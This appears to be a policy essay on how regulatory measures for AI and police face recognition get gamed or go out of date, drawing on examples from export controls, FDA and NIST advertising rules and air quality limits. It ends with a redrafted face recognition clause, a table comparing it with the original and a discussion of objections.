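A regulator could refuse to count any AI safety score that correlates strongly with general ability. This would directly weaken the incentive to raise capability, but it would also discard useful tests. For example, truthfulness scores rise with ability, but truthful models still protect their users. The correlations also depend on which models are compared, so a test might count one year and not the next.

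A less wasteful method is to compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose models at one level of ability usually resist 80 percent of misuse attempts and models at the next level resist 90 percent. A developer that went from 80 to 90 percent just by building a bigger model would get no credit, while one that went from 80 to 88 percent at the same level would get credit for 8 points. Developers could game this method by deliberately doing badly on the ability tests. California, New York and the EU have not tried either method in their frontier AI rules, since none requires a safety score.

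It is easier to set duties unrelated to how well a product performs. A law can require police to delete the faces of passers-by within a second, or a developer to protect its model's weights from theft. These duties cost money and firms may comply only on paper, but meeting them does not make a system better at recognizing faces or writing malware.

### Stop firms from presenting a pass as approval

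Limits on advertising are aimed at the third premise. For NIST's calibration and testing services, *Use of results or reports* in the Code of Federal Regulations forbids advertising meant to make people buy a product "because of NIST test reports or results". NIST's agreement with face recognition vendors is much looser. They may use their results as they like if they add a link and a sentence saying that NIST does not endorse any product. ID R&D, which makes software that detects when someone holds a photograph up to a camera, advertises its top rankings before printing the sentence, so readers still learn that it came first.

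US rules penalize medical device companies for implying official approval they don't have. A company can sell many devices after notifying the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are equivalent to devices already on the market. If it implies that this notification amounts to official approval, it has misbranded the device, according to FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) describes warning letters the FDA sent to companies over such claims. The law also used to bar companies from mentioning FDA approval in labeling or advertising even when they had it, but Congress repealed that restriction in 1997, according to FDA's *Labeling Requirements*.

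False claims about bias are already risky for American vendors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim that its face recognition had no gender or racial bias. The resulting order bars the company from misrepresenting how well the software works for different groups, but it does not stop the company from using a true result to suggest that the product is acceptable in every other way. To prevent this, legislators could borrow from the *Limitation on endorsements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which bars distributors certified by the US ocean agency from implying in any way that certification is an endorsement.

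A total ban on citing results would go too far, because buyers need the figures, competition over them has improved face recognition, and American courts protect truthful advertising. A rule that bound only vendors would miss exaggerated claims by officials. The Home Office, for example, described its new algorithm as "without bias" but left out the settings.

### Make firms pay for actual harm

Liability replaces the score with a payment for harm. The first premise then no longer holds, because the rule does not define the harm as a gap. Courts already award damages for defective products and wrongful arrests.

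To sue successfully, victims have to know what happened and be able to prove it. People in Britain who become suspects after a database search may be unable to sue because they never learn that software picked them out. Suppose a wrongful arrest does $50,000 of harm, but only one victim in ten recovers that amount by suing. The police can then expect to pay $5,000 per wrongful arrest.

Liability also does little to deter accurate surveillance unless the surveillance itself is unlawful. It can even give firms a reason to make their software more capable, because fewer errors lead to fewer claims per scan, which makes it cheaper to scan more people.

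Singh and colleagues propose a scheme between a score and liability, in which a firm's license gains or loses value as results come in. Suppose the law requires 90 percent accuracy and a firm pays a fee of 15 for a license worth 15. The firm chooses how much to bet on its accuracy, here one half. Each right answer multiplies the license's value by 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.9), or 1.05, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 + ½ × (0 − 0.9), or 0.55. After 100 cases, the license is worth about 78 if the system got 95 right, and about 0.12 if it got 85 right. A system that is exactly 90 percent accurate breaks even on average, so only a firm that expects to do better has a reason to enter.

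This puts the burden of proof on the firm, which knows its system best. But the license rewards extra accuracy up to a cap, so it suits a tumor detector much better than a surveillance system.

### How legal measures go out of date

A measure that works when legislators choose it can stop working later. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* distinguishes a rule's purpose, the text meant to achieve it, and the effect once officials and courts apply the text. A rule is misspecified if its effect does not serve its purpose, usually because the text relies on a poor proxy. A rule may cover too much, like Nevada's law on driverless cars, or too little, like the 1967 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would come down before completing a full orbit.

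American export controls on supercomputers went wrong gradually. The government restricted exports of any computer above a certain speed to keep other countries from using powerful computers to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations per second. Foreign firms soon sold faster computers, and the limit mostly hurt American exporters. The government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the limit three more times in 2000, to a final 85,000 million, more than 400 times the 1991 limit.

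By then the measure itself had failed. In the late 1990s people learned to link ordinary computers into clusters faster than most supercomputers, so a buyer could get around any limit by ordering many small machines. The government kept using the measure until 2006.

Firms can also design products to stay just inside a limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. A year later the Commerce Department banned those too, with a rule that took effect in less than a week.

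The article recommends regular reviews, faster ways to update a rule's numbers, and a clause stating the rule's purpose, which courts would use to interpret those numbers. These remedies limit how long a firm can benefit from a score that no longer tracks the harm. But the article acknowledges that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat reviews as a formality.

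Air quality limits are a more encouraging example. The EPA must review them every five years, and its annual limit for fine particles fell from 15 micrograms per cubic meter in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. But setting a stricter limit does not ensure compliance. In 2024 California was still seeking more time for the San Joaquin Valley to meet the 1997 limit.

Letting a law's purpose override a test score makes the law less predictable. A carmaker could pass the official test and still be fined because its cars pollute too much on the road. That would be fair to a company that had rigged the test, but an honest company could not be sure in advance that it was complying. Legislators could limit the override to firms that knew their score was misleading.

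### Proposals for escaping the measurement trap

A summer 2026 article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that every measure becomes less reliable once firms have a strong reason to do well on it. It therefore recommends that regulators supervise their own tests as well as the products. They would regularly ask who a system is harming and what would count as evidence of failure, instead of checking only whether it has met a numerical target.

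Regulators would also use several measures at once. For hiring software, they could measure how well it picks suitable candidates, whether it selects groups at equal rates, and whether its results hold up on different sets of applicants. They would watch for signs that a test is becoming less useful, such as a sudden jump in scores, leading systems scoring nearly the same, or gains that do not show up in real use. Each set of tests would expire unless someone confirmed that it still worked, and a separate body would be responsible for evaluating the tests.

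Measures used in regulation do not inevitably decay. US exhaust limits measured the pollutants themselves, and decades later they still correspond to cleaner exhaust. A proxy further from the harm, such as a set of exam questions for a chatbot, is much more likely to stop tracking it. Singh and colleagues found that using several measures also has a weakness, because a firm may be able to pass a checklist by mixing systems that each fail a different item.

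An expiry date is useful only if the law says what happens next. Firms gain by blocking the renewal of a safety duty that expires, but if a permission expires, they have to persuade legislators to renew it. Virginia's 2022 face recognition act put the expiry date on the permission, so the earlier near-prohibition for campus police returned when the act lapsed.

### Redrafting one clause

A law on live face recognition by police might say only that "the system shall show no material performance difference between groups". A vendor could comply by making the software worse for the best-served group, and police could then scan as many people as they liked. The following version applies the remedies that fit this case, and its numbers are only examples.

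1. The purpose of this law is to prevent wrongful stops and to limit how many people the police scan. Courts shall interpret its numbers in that light. A test result is not a reason to allow or extend any use.
2. Police may use live face recognition only to find a missing person or someone wanted for a listed serious crime, and only if a judge has approved the deployment.
3. A force may scan no more than 1,000,000 faces a year, against watchlists of no more than 1,800 photographs.
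4. For each listed group, the system shall give no more than 1 false alert per 10,000 people scanned. A vendor may not meet this limit by switching between systems.
5. A public body shall choose the tester and pay it from a levy on vendors. The tester shall examine the version in use, with new images and unannounced visits, and publish both kinds of error for each group.
6. No vendor or public body may present a pass as approval of the product or its use.
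7. A force shall tell people when it has stopped them because of a match, and shall pay a fixed sum to anyone it stops because of a wrong one.
8. The permission in paragraph 2 ends after four years unless the legislature renews it.

| What happens | Original clause | New text |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor worsens results for the best-served group | Permits it, and it helps the vendor pass | Permits it within the limit, but it does not help the vendor pass |
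| A vendor raises the match threshold to reduce false alerts | Permits it if the gap stays small | Permits it |
| Police identify everyone at a demonstration | Permits it | Forbids it |
| Police buy better software and scan 20,000,000 faces | Permits it | Forbids it |
| Police look for a missing teenager | Permits it | Permits it with a judge's approval |
| A vendor publishes its true error rates | Permits it | Permits it, unless it implies approval |
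| The system finds wanted Black people more often than wanted white people | Forbids it if the gap is material | Permits it, but the tester must publish the gap |

Paragraph 4 sets a limit for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. A vendor can meet it by raising the match threshold, which does not make the software more powerful. The text sets no minimum for correct matches, because a minimum would require vendors to recognize more people.

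The last row of the table shows the drawback of that choice. The disparity that researchers found in Essex could violate the original clause but not the new one. Legislators who care more about equal enforcement than about the amount of surveillance might add a limit on that disparity and accept that vendors would probably meet it by getting better at recognizing white people.

The false alert limit is also hard to check for small groups. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 still has a 5 percent chance of giving no false alerts in 30,000 scans. A tester would therefore need at least 30,000 scans of a group without a false alert to be reasonably sure that the group's rate is below the limit. For a small group this could take years, unless several forces that use the same software combine their results.

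### Objections

Technology companies and police forces can fairly object that bans freeze useful technology. A ban written in 2019 may still apply to a product that has changed completely by 2026. The redrafted law reduces this risk by permitting specific uses and making the legislature revisit them every four years. Legislators can also lift a ban, which is often easier than removing a system that police have bought and come to depend on. This is a reason to decide early whether police may use a system.

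O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, suggest another way to avoid regulating too soon. A safety law would take effect only once AI tools could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, the law starts a month after the US commerce secretary finds a tool that can determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent, for at most $10,000 per check. This would help small firms, but the law would not protect the public until the tool existed. Developers might also learn to build models that the tool misclassifies.

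The exact number in a cap is arbitrary, like a speed limit, because nothing important changes between the millionth scan and the next one. A limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it more easily than an order to drive safely. Legislators should still be able to explain the rough size of a cap. After its pause, Essex Police scanned about 16,000 faces per deployment, so a cap of 1,000,000 scans a year would allow about 62 deployments of that size. Unlike the limit on supercomputers, a cap on scans does not become obsolete as computers get faster, because it limits the surveillance itself.

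Liability comes too late for severe harm. Compensation could not give Christopher Gatlin back his 17 months in jail, and no AI company could pay for the damage from a successful biological attack. Liability works best for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough for the responsible firm to pay for. Other harms require tests and limits before release.

Regulators need numbers. Some laws succeed without them, such as the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes agreements in restraint of trade illegal. But courts have to work out what such laws mean case by case, and an inspector with a list of 32 companies to check needs something more definite. The original clause had no numbers. The redrafted law limits the number of scans, the length of the watchlist and the rate of false alerts, and the police get no extra scans if a vendor's false alert rate is below the limit.
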